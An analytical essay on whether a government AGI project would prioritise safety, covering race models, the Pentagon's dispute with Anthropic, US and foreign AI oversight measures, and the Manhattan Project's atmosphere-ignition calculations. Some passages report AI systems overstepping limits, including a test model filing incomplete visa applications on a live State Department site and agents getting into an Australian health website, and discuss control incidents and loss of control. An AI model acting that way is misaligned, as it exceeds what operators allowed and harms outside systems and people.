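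Finally, the chaser in the model can respond to a leader only by going faster, but a real state can also steal the leader's work, block its supplies or attack it.

### How a merger would change the lead

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider how centralising Western AGI development would affect the race with China in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note they describe as rough. Pooling all Western computing power should speed the project up. This could reduce racing, because a country that gets further ahead early has more room to slow down later. They think a slowdown would be most valuable between human-level and superintelligent AI, when the systems first become able to threaten humanity's survival.

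They also describe several ways the lead could fail to grow. China might centralise its own labs, perhaps more quickly and efficiently than the United States. A single American project would probably be more bureaucratic than several companies and might produce fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, or try harder to steal the models.

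Even with a larger lead, a government project might not slow down for safety. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that if the government had created the project to beat China, slowing down at the crucial time could become politically harder. A president who had asked Congress for hundreds of billions of dollars to win a race would have to explain why the project was slowing down while ahead. A company's managers can delay a model without breaking a promise to voters, although they have made other promises to their investors.

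A merger would also end any race to the top between domestic labs, and with it their reasons to examine one another's systems. Teams inside the project might still race one another.

Hadshar and Davidson compare a single project both with the present situation and with private labs under good regulation. The case for merging is much weaker in the second comparison. In the worked example, the companies could sustain safety of only 0.2 because a domestic competitor was close behind. If every domestic lab had to meet the same high standard, only the foreign rival would limit the leader's safety, and the leader could sustain 0.6 without a merger. Regulation might also alarm Beijing less than a national AGI programme would. But the domestic rules would have to work, and Hadshar and Davidson concede that good regulation is hard in such a new field.

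Their best guess is that centralisation would be bad overall, mainly because it concentrates power. They expect it to intensify racing with China, though with little confidence, and say they could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to compete or the American merger goes unusually smoothly.

Much depends on whether China is now racing to superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that it is. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little sign in China's public words or conduct that it is trying to get there first. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. The US has not consistently acted as if it were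 in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips.

This evidence comes from public behaviour, so it can't rule out a secret Chinese programme. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, the US is in an unusually good position, with a long lead over a country that isn't trying to close it. An American project whose declared purpose was to win could lose that advantage by persuading China to start competing.

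### Sabotage, war and the "Manhattan Trap"

Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, though such enmity is possible between states. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. In the two-team case above, the extra enmity would not reduce the leader's safety, because at e = 1 the leader's safety already equals its lead, and a chaser that has dropped every precaution can only draw level. A government that wanted even more strongly to stop the leader would need means other than dropping precautions.

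*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the usual case for racing to build artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks) gives rivals a strong reason to attack an American project. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want to survive. If so, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence, because superintelligence might make its nuclear deterrent useless. The rival would then have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.

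This leaves the project with a dilemma. If foreign spies can steal its work, rivals keep pace and the expensive lead disappears. If they can't, rivals have more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman see three ways out and reject them all:

- Rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win.
- The US might hide its progress, but rivals could watch its power use, supply chains and researchers.
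- Rivals might think they could still win. The race would then be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

The dilemma leaves out some possibilities. Spies might steal some methods and miss others, which would shorten the lead without ending it. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, strikes might fail to destroy a dispersed programme, and neither the US nor China would lightly go to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues consider an attack more likely if AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the side that was behind regularly turned to military conflict, but players in a war game don't risk losing their own cities.

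States have come close to such a war before. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of escalation to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*.

The argument applies more to superintelligence than to AGI. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case being first would matter less and rivals would have less reason to attack. A government could therefore lower the danger by funding only AGI, if it could convince other governments that it would stop there.

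### Whether states are bound to race

Katzke and Futerman think the race between states is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Many people instead describe the race between states, like the one between labs, as a prisoner's dilemma.

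With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. That threshold is very low, but it depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, each state would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back. If it were more than 10, the game would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma.

So the disagreement is largely about how much winning alone is worth. Katzke and Futerman think it is worth little, because the winner might lose control of its system or provoke a war. Even a controllable superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enough power to overthrow their own democracy. Most citizens should count that as a loss, but the leaders deciding whether to race might not if they expected to be among those few. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*,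 also use a formal model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman give a second, less encouraging example. Suppose the US is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20% chance China will build it, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, accepting a 10% chance of human extinction even though no shareholders or customers are pushing it to.

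### Seven ways for a national project to fail

Barnett and Scher list seven ways an American national project could go wrong. The US might have too small a lead, or dangerous abilities might spread to terrorists. The project might start a war. It might run out of computing power or hit a technical limit. It might build AI that its makers can't control. Even a working system might not give the US the decisive advantage it wanted. Someone might also use the system to seize power.

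In one of their examples of losing control, alignment turns out to be easy, but people rush and fail anyway. A project with more time could avoid that failure, though a few extra months would make little difference if alignment turns out to be very hard. More safety spending also wouldn't help much with several of the other failures. A perfectly controllable system could still frighten a rival into war, and it would be more useful than an uncontrollable one to someone planning a coup.

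Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high for both a national project and today's lightly regulated companies. They think a national project would reduce the risk of misuse from high to low, but raise the risks of war and of a permanent bad regime from medium to high. These ratings are the judgement of two people who think near-term superintelligence would cause human extinction by default, and more optimistic researchers would probably rate the risks differently. Barnett and Scher do see one clear safety benefit in centralisation. A government that later wanted to slow down would have fewer developers to coordinate, and it could redirect the project to build the technology needed to enforce a halt.

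### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in June 2024. In *The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that no start-up can handle superintelligence and that the national-security state will inevitably get involved. He expects something short of outright nationalisation, in which the labs might merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. The venture's relationship with the Defense Department would resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's.

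Part of Aschenbrenner's argument is that competing labs might race through the most dangerous period. They might all want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, but they could do so only by coordinating, whereas a merged project could simply decide to. This is a real advantage, and it corresponds to the step from 0.2 to 0.6 in the worked example. He doubts that regulation could do the same job, because he expects a year in which the situation changes every week and officials must make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data. He also thinks private labs can't protect their models from Chinese spies, which would leave them with no lead to use for safety work.

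But in his own example, a public project faces the same kind of time pressure as a company, with higher stakes. Its leaders see worrying alignment results and wonder whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen their model and is racing ahead. He says he isn't confident that a government would handle this well, only that it would do better than start-ups.

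Rendall and colleagues object that his plan assumes too much. It needs the US to reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and then to make China accept American safety rules. It also needs the US government to want safety rules, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned. They quote the president: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government with that attitude might use a long lead to get further ahead.

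Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist "by 27/28", and elsewhere in the essay he put its start between late 2026 and 2028. As of December 2026, that period has barely begun, so the forecast hasn't failed. Some of the earlier steps have happened roughly as he described. He expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI systems hacking into critical infrastructure, to change the mood in Washington. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a milder event of that kind, and the government has since set up a task force and persuaded companies to sign a voluntary accord.

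The rest of Aschenbrenner's forecast still looks distant. The leading labs have not merged, and no core research team is known to have moved to a secure government site. He expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, but in 2026 it turned down the far smaller request for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office. Private investors have supplied the money instead, which removes one of his reasons for expecting Congress to take part. A government that wanted control would therefore have to impose it on companies that didn't need its funds. Washington could still change course quickly, as he says it did in March 2020, when the country shut down and Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks.

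### Being first or building a controllable system

In the race model, the leader takes as many safety precautions as its lead allows, because it wants a working AI and gains nothing from recklessness. A real project could take fewer. Its stated mission would influence that choice, since officials use the mission to set targets, defend budgets and decide whom to promote.

Suppose two projects are each six months ahead of their nearest rival. The first has orders to reach AGI before China. If its director takes three months for extra tests, the project loses half the lead its sponsors care about, and the director has little to show them in return. The second has orders to build a system its operators can control. It can't begin a new training run without a safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe enough), so the same three months of tests are part of its director's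 job.

The difference also affects how each project would weigh a risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that another year of work would cut the chance of losing control from 10% to 4% but give the rival a 5% chance of finishing first. A government that considered the two outcomes equally bad should accept the delay, because the total chance of a bad outcome would fall from 10% to just under 9%. A project judged only on whether it came first would refuse, because its chance of winning would fall from 100% to 95%.

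However, a mission to build controllable systems wouldn't slow the rival down. If the second project learned that China was three weeks behind, its director would have to choose between shortening a test and letting China finish first. A project could keep to its mission by accepting second place, but few governments would fund it on those terms.

A project's mission can also affect how rivals react. Katzke and Futerman point out that American advocates have openly described AI as a route to lasting military superiority, which gives China and Russia good reason to fear for their security. A project focused on keeping AI under control might frighten them less, especially if it shared what it learned. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share its alignment methods. During the Cold War, the US shared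 information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

A promise to keep superintelligence under control may not reassure a rival much on its own, because a superintelligence that reliably obeys the American government would also be an excellent weapon. The rival would want to know what the government intended to do with it. Aschenbrenner proposes that the US promise not to use superintelligence offensively against countries that give up their own projects, and to share its peaceful benefits with them. In the model, a credible promise would lower enmity, which would let the leader sustain more safety with the same lead. But rivals would find it hard to believe a country that was about to become too powerful for anyone to hold to its word. Giving them a share in running the project could make the promise more believable.

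## What governments have asked of AI companies

Officials would run any national AGI project, and they already have considerable power over AI developers as customers, regulators and funders. How they have used this power is the closest available test of the third premise, that a public project would spend its spare money, computing power and time on safety.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only model permitted to handle classified military data, according to Common Dreams. Anthropic's terms ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

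In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) wrote that officials had threatened to drop Claude, to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the safeguards. A supply chain risk designation lets the department bar a company's products from its own systems and its contractors' military work. Amodei called the last two threats "inherently contradictory" because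 one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It added that, as far as it knew, its exceptions for these two uses had not affected any government mission.

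NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* reported that the department called the limits unworkable. The department later told a court that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Someone could also think autonomous weapons are very dangerous and still believe that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful weapons the country uses.

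### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, when the US was mobilising for the Korean War. According to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, the Act lets the president offer loans and other incentives to increase production of critical goods, set up voluntary agreements with industry, and make companies fill defence orders first. It also lets the government demand information from companies.

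A president can use the Defense Production Act for or against safety. In October 2023, President Biden used it to order developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results. The Act also gives companies in a voluntary agreement a defence against antitrust claims, so a president might be able to use it to help labs slow down together. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, however, threatened to use it to make a lab drop its safeguards.

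It is unclear what the department could have required of Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. An order for the Claude that Anthropic already sold, but on different contract terms, would have looked much like an ordinary defence order, but an order to retrain Claude to refuse fewer requests would have required a product that Anthropic didn't make. In *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, two Democratic senators objected that Congress had passed the Act to respond to emergencies and protect national security. In the end, Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation.

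### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. It relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation under the first law. She found that the department had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic and had violated its right to free speech, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

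On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The first law deals with sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026), so the majority did not require hostile intent. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic later resolved the refusals (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The majority also concluded that the department was reacting to a rejected contract term and not to Anthropic's public statements about AI safety, which is nearly the opposite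 of what Lin found.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant it, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

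The same day, Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader ban than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. The appeals court's account of the contract is closer to Anthropic's. The Pentagon had kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, so at least some officers must have found it reliable enough to be useful.

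### Limits on use and the cost of oversight

The department objected to limits on what a customer may do with a finished model. It did not ask Anthropic to test Claude less or to cut its alignment research. Most safety costs come from building and supervising the model, and the surveillance limit has very little to do with those costs, because a perfectly controllable AI system would be very good at spying on people.

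The weapons limit is more relevant. Requiring a person to approve every attack gives the military human oversight but slows it down. Anthropic's claim that current models are too unreliable to attack without such approval is a safety argument. The department would not let a supplier impose this requirement, but it might still choose to accept slower attacks in exchange for oversight. Its own policy, adopted in 2012 and updated in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

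The appeals court's reasoning could also affect how developers train their models. Developers commonly teach models to refuse dangerous requests as a safety measure, but the majority accepted a refusal as evidence of a security risk. A military AGI project would probably train its models to refuse its own officers less often. That might save lives in an emergency, but it would remove a possible obstacle to illegal orders.

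Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence that a government can make safety more expensive for a company. Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), though no court has confirmed the figure. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic's request for a rehearing warned that companies could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A lab that fears such punishment has a reason to give up a safeguard even if its investors and other customers want to keep it.

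This evidence only modestly supports the view that a government project would devote too little to oversight. It does suggest that a security agency may prioritise its freedom to act over a developer's judgement that a system isn't ready.

### Repealed rules and voluntary promises

Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The repeal saved the labs little time or money, because the order had never required them to pass a test or delay a release. But the government lost a legal right to information that it would need before it could ask for anything more demanding.

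In late September 2026, Trump also spoke against slowing AI down, saying the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he does not want regulation to stifle AI development.

Days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which promises internal safety teams and external auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) points out. The companies pay for the work, so the accord is little evidence of how much the government itself would spend.

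The White House took a similar approach to testing before release. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House framework for vetting frontier models would be voluntary and that only a select group of companies would know the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it involves one week of testing or three months.

The US government has imposed much heavier burdens when it saw a threat to national security. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing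 the model’s return* does not suggest that these commitments included slower development. DW reported that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

For 18 days, the state made a lab give up revenue from its best products, which is more than any of the voluntary schemes has done. But the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the worry as "diversion risks", meaning that the models might reach the wrong people, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The order let Americans keep using the models, so it did little about the danger that the models themselves would get out of control.

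### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the president wanted to ensure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that Americans' interests came first (Political Wire, *New AI Czar Unveils Goals*, 2026). The Force also has to reconcile deeply divided factions in the Cabinet (Curi, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026), so its priorities could change.

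That month, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model had searched for the real form after a practice version failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm.

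At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the White House's AI task force adopted a charter and commissioned a study of AI risks, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also chose Emil Michael, Anthropic's opponent in the Pentagon dispute, to design a system for reporting incidents. Labs may be less candid with him because he has called one of them a security risk.

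The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling what they call control incidents, in which an AI agent exceeds its operator's limits without being told to. Hoefer explains that an event can count even if it affects nobody outside the lab, and that the agencies also want to hear about near-misses. Under the practices, developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause of an incident and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. The request to strengthen controls before restarting is the closest the administration has come to asking labs for time, because a serious flaw may take weeks to fix.

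Clayton has since said that the Force is considering mandatory reporting, though he also wants to avoid "holding people back from making these developments". In November the Justice Department set up its own task force, aimed at fraudsters, international criminals and foreign states that might compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

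The Force has until about mid-February 2027, 120 days in all, to report, so any verdict on it is provisional. So far it has mostly asked labs for information, which burdens them much less than delay would. Its charter also calls for an assessment of the harm that excessive regulation might do. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the Force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress.

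### Public money for research and testing

The Genesis Mission may be a better guide to a government project, because federal agencies are spending their own money on it. In December 2025, 24 technology companies attended its first official meeting with industry, according to *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025). *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission* (Nextgov, 2025) reported that OpenAI used the meeting to highlight its earlier work putting frontier models on supercomputers at the nuclear-weapons laboratories.

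The executive order behind Genesis has rules on classified information, cybersecurity, supply chains and the vetting of outside collaborators, which protect the programme against spies and thieves. It has no comparable rules for checking whether an AI system that plans experiments is following its instructions, although the national laboratories have their own safety rules. This omission may not matter for a model that predicts the properties of a new alloy, but it would matter much more in a programme that trained general-purpose agents.

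Some governments pay for AI safety work directly. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a task force with £100 million of public funding, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and publishes some of the results. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with several partners. The fund supports the kind of research that Hammond thinks companies neglect, but on a far smaller scale than he proposed.

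The institute shows that a state can pay experts to look for dangers without building AGI itself. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists government evaluators among those who brought recent AI incidents to public attention. But British law does not oblige labs to give the institute a model before release or to wait for its results, and the institute cannot make a lab spend two months fixing a problem it finds.

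The US set up a similar institute under Biden. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. Government testing therefore continued after the change of president, but with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness.

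Australia has proposed going further than either country. In November 2026, its government announced a plan to require frontier AI companies to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly, with "significant penalties" for those that don't comply. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law yet. On the day of the announcement, the government also published recommendations from a review of how OpenAI agents had got into one of its health websites.

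Australia has no leading AI lab, so most of the burden of its rules would fall on foreign companies. A government that owned an AGI project would have to accept the delays from such rules itself. Australia's plan therefore shows that a government can want more safety, but not that it would accept that burden on its own project.

### What China has required

China makes its AI companies pay for some testing. Under 2023 rules, they must carry out a security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI service to the public. A 2024 technical standard calls for them to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Many of these concern forbidden political content, though the standard also covers discrimination and privacy. So the Chinese state is willing to delay commercial products, but largely to control what people see in their output.

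China's official framework for AI safety, published in 2024 and updated in 2025, discusses the danger of people losing control of AI. It does not show how much the state spends on preventing this, and outsiders have no reliable figure. The government could be secretly funding a great deal of this work, or almost none.

Governments may also differ from other groups in how much they care about safety. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that in consultations before a 2026 international AI meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. This is weak evidence about how a government AGI project would treat safety, because many of those governments were probably worried about having too little access to AI, and few could afford to build a frontier model.

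### From supervising companies to running a project

A government that asks a company for an audit or a delay doesn't have to pay for it. If it ran the project itself, the same officials would have to explain the cost and delay to the president and the generals. They may therefore ask more of companies than they would of their own project. But they might be more careful with their own system, since they couldn't blame a company if the system caused a disaster.

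It is also unclear who would enforce the rules on a national project. Clayton has told developers that "if your product does that, you are responsible", and named the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department as the enforcers, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. In a national project the government would own the product, so one part of the executive branch would have to act against another, perhaps against the president's wishes.

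The American record also comes mostly from one administration, and policy can change quickly. Biden's reporting order lasted less than 15 months. A national project would probably take several years, long enough for at least one change of president or Congress. If a safety rule rested only on an executive order, a new president could revoke it on the first day of the term, whereas repealing a law would require a vote in Congress.

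The record of government demands is most informative about security. The US government has repeatedly used its power to keep AI away from foreign rivals and criminals, and has accepted commercial losses to do so. A national project would therefore probably spend heavily on guarding its models and on testing whether they could help with hacking or biological weapons. There is much less reason to expect the project to hold back a working model for six months because its researchers don't understand why the model behaves as it does. No government is publicly known to have required such a delay from a company, or to have faced that choice with a frontier model of its own.

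## The Trinity test and the wartime safety calculations

The Manhattan Project is probably the closest any state has come to the choice that a national AGI project might face. It had no customers or investors, cost more than $2 billion, and had a higher priority than any other American war programme. Its leaders once had to consider whether their work might kill everyone on Earth. The danger turned out to be imaginary, but they did not know that when they first heard of it, so their response is some evidence of how a government under pressure treats such a risk.

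### The fear of setting the air on fire

Atomic bombs release energy by splitting heavy nuclei such as uranium (fission). Light nuclei can also release energy by joining together (fusion), but only at very high temperatures. In July 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, held a meeting in Berkeley on bomb physics. The physicists there included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller wanted to use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He then asked what the same heat would do to the air.

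Nitrogen makes up nearly four-fifths of the air. If a bomb made some of it fuse, the energy released might fuse the nitrogen around it, and the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. The physicists also worried about the hydrogen in water vapour and the oceans.

Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel by train to Michigan, where his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, was on holiday. Bethe, meanwhile, worked on the problem. He told the science writer John Horgan in a 1991 interview that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" (transcript in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). A scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory tells a version in which Bethe came back after an hour and said "rubbish".

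Philip Ball writes in *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (Nautilus, 2023) that Compton and Oppenheimer decided to keep working on the bomb while they estimated the risk. This was reasonable, because the first explosion was still years away and a pause would have made nobody safer. The scare may have helped the project grow. Teller recalled in a Web of Stories interview that Compton treated it as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb physicists a separate laboratory.

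### How the calculation works

A fire spreads if each burning patch gives its surroundings more heat than it loses. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin applied this criterion to the air in a secret report dated 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*.

They first estimated the energy that fusion would produce. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse and break up into magnesium and helium, they release 17.7 million electron volts (MeV). Physicists also use this unit for temperature, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees Celsius. Each nitrogen nucleus gains energy at an average rate of

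½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV per second

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The cross section, σ, is the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another for fusion. The angle brackets stand for an average over all the speeds in the hot gas, and the factor of one half accounts for each reaction using up two nuclei. At 1 MeV, with the largest cross section the three physicists assumed, a nucleus would take about 21 millionths of a second to fuse.

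The fragments from fusion heat the nuclei around them, and those nuclei heat the electrons. The electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them, and this energy escapes because air is transparent to those X-rays. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the electrons radiate it.

Nobody had measured σ for two nitrogen nuclei, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic case, any two nuclei that came close enough to touch would fuse, however slowly they were moving. They also assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV. They divided the energy lost by the energy gained and called the result the safety factor. A factor above 1 means the reaction dies out.

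Yiu (2020) reports in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* that at about 11 billion degrees, the energy lost was roughly a thousand times the energy gained. This ratio, the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose, because hotter nuclei can more easily overcome the electrical force that pushes them apart. It was only about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 MeV.

A factor of 1.6 would be an alarmingly small margin only if a bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The reaction would need a large region of hot air to keep going, because the fusion fragments would escape a small one before giving up their energy. By the report's figures, heating a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Real bombs heat the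 air to tens of millions of degrees, less than a thousandth of 10 MeV. In a very large fireball, escaping X-rays would also collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they cited "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" as reasons for more work. They could not quite rule out the air burning in some less simple way. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

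### What the physicists knew before the test

By the time of the test in July 1945, the physicists had Bethe's check from 1942 and a fuller calculation from the early period at Los Alamos, though not yet the 1946 report. The fuller calculation assumed the highest cross sections that theory allowed and still showed losses exceeding gains by a factor of 60 at 3 MeV, more than a hundred times the temperature of a fission explosion. Nautilus quotes the project's official historian, David Hawkins, who wrote in 1947 that "science and common sense" had ruled out ignition.

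Bethe told Horgan it was "absolutely clear" before the test that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. During the countdown, he worried only that the initiator, which he had helped design, might fail. The physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite.

The physicists still had no measurements of nitrogen fusion, and Wiescher and Langanke (2024) stress in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that without them nobody could call ignition impossible. In the early 1950s, the government built an accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to measure the cross sections, but did not tell the experimenters why it wanted them. Fusion proved less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. The government had funded the calculation before the Trinity test, but it did not fund the experiment until the United States had set off many more bombs.

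### Compton's three in a million

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an article about Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She wrote that he would have abandoned the project if the calculated chance of the bomb vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She reported that the figure was slightly lower and the work continued. Writers on AI and other catastrophic risks now often cite this as the one occasion when a project set a numerical limit on the risk of human extinction.

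The story is doubtful. Ball notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. In the memoir, Compton says the bombs must never be made unless the physicists reach a firm and reliable conclusion that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea. He gives no numerical limit there.

Buck also quotes Compton as preferring "the slavery of the Nazis" to a gamble with humanity's survival, which fits poorly with accepting a three-in-a-million risk. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. If so, it is hard to see how Compton could have compared their result with a limit.

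The number has also changed in retelling. In 1975, H. C. Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as the probability the physicists had calculated. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had never been any such probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote, as Yiu recounts. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is one-ninth of Buck's figure.

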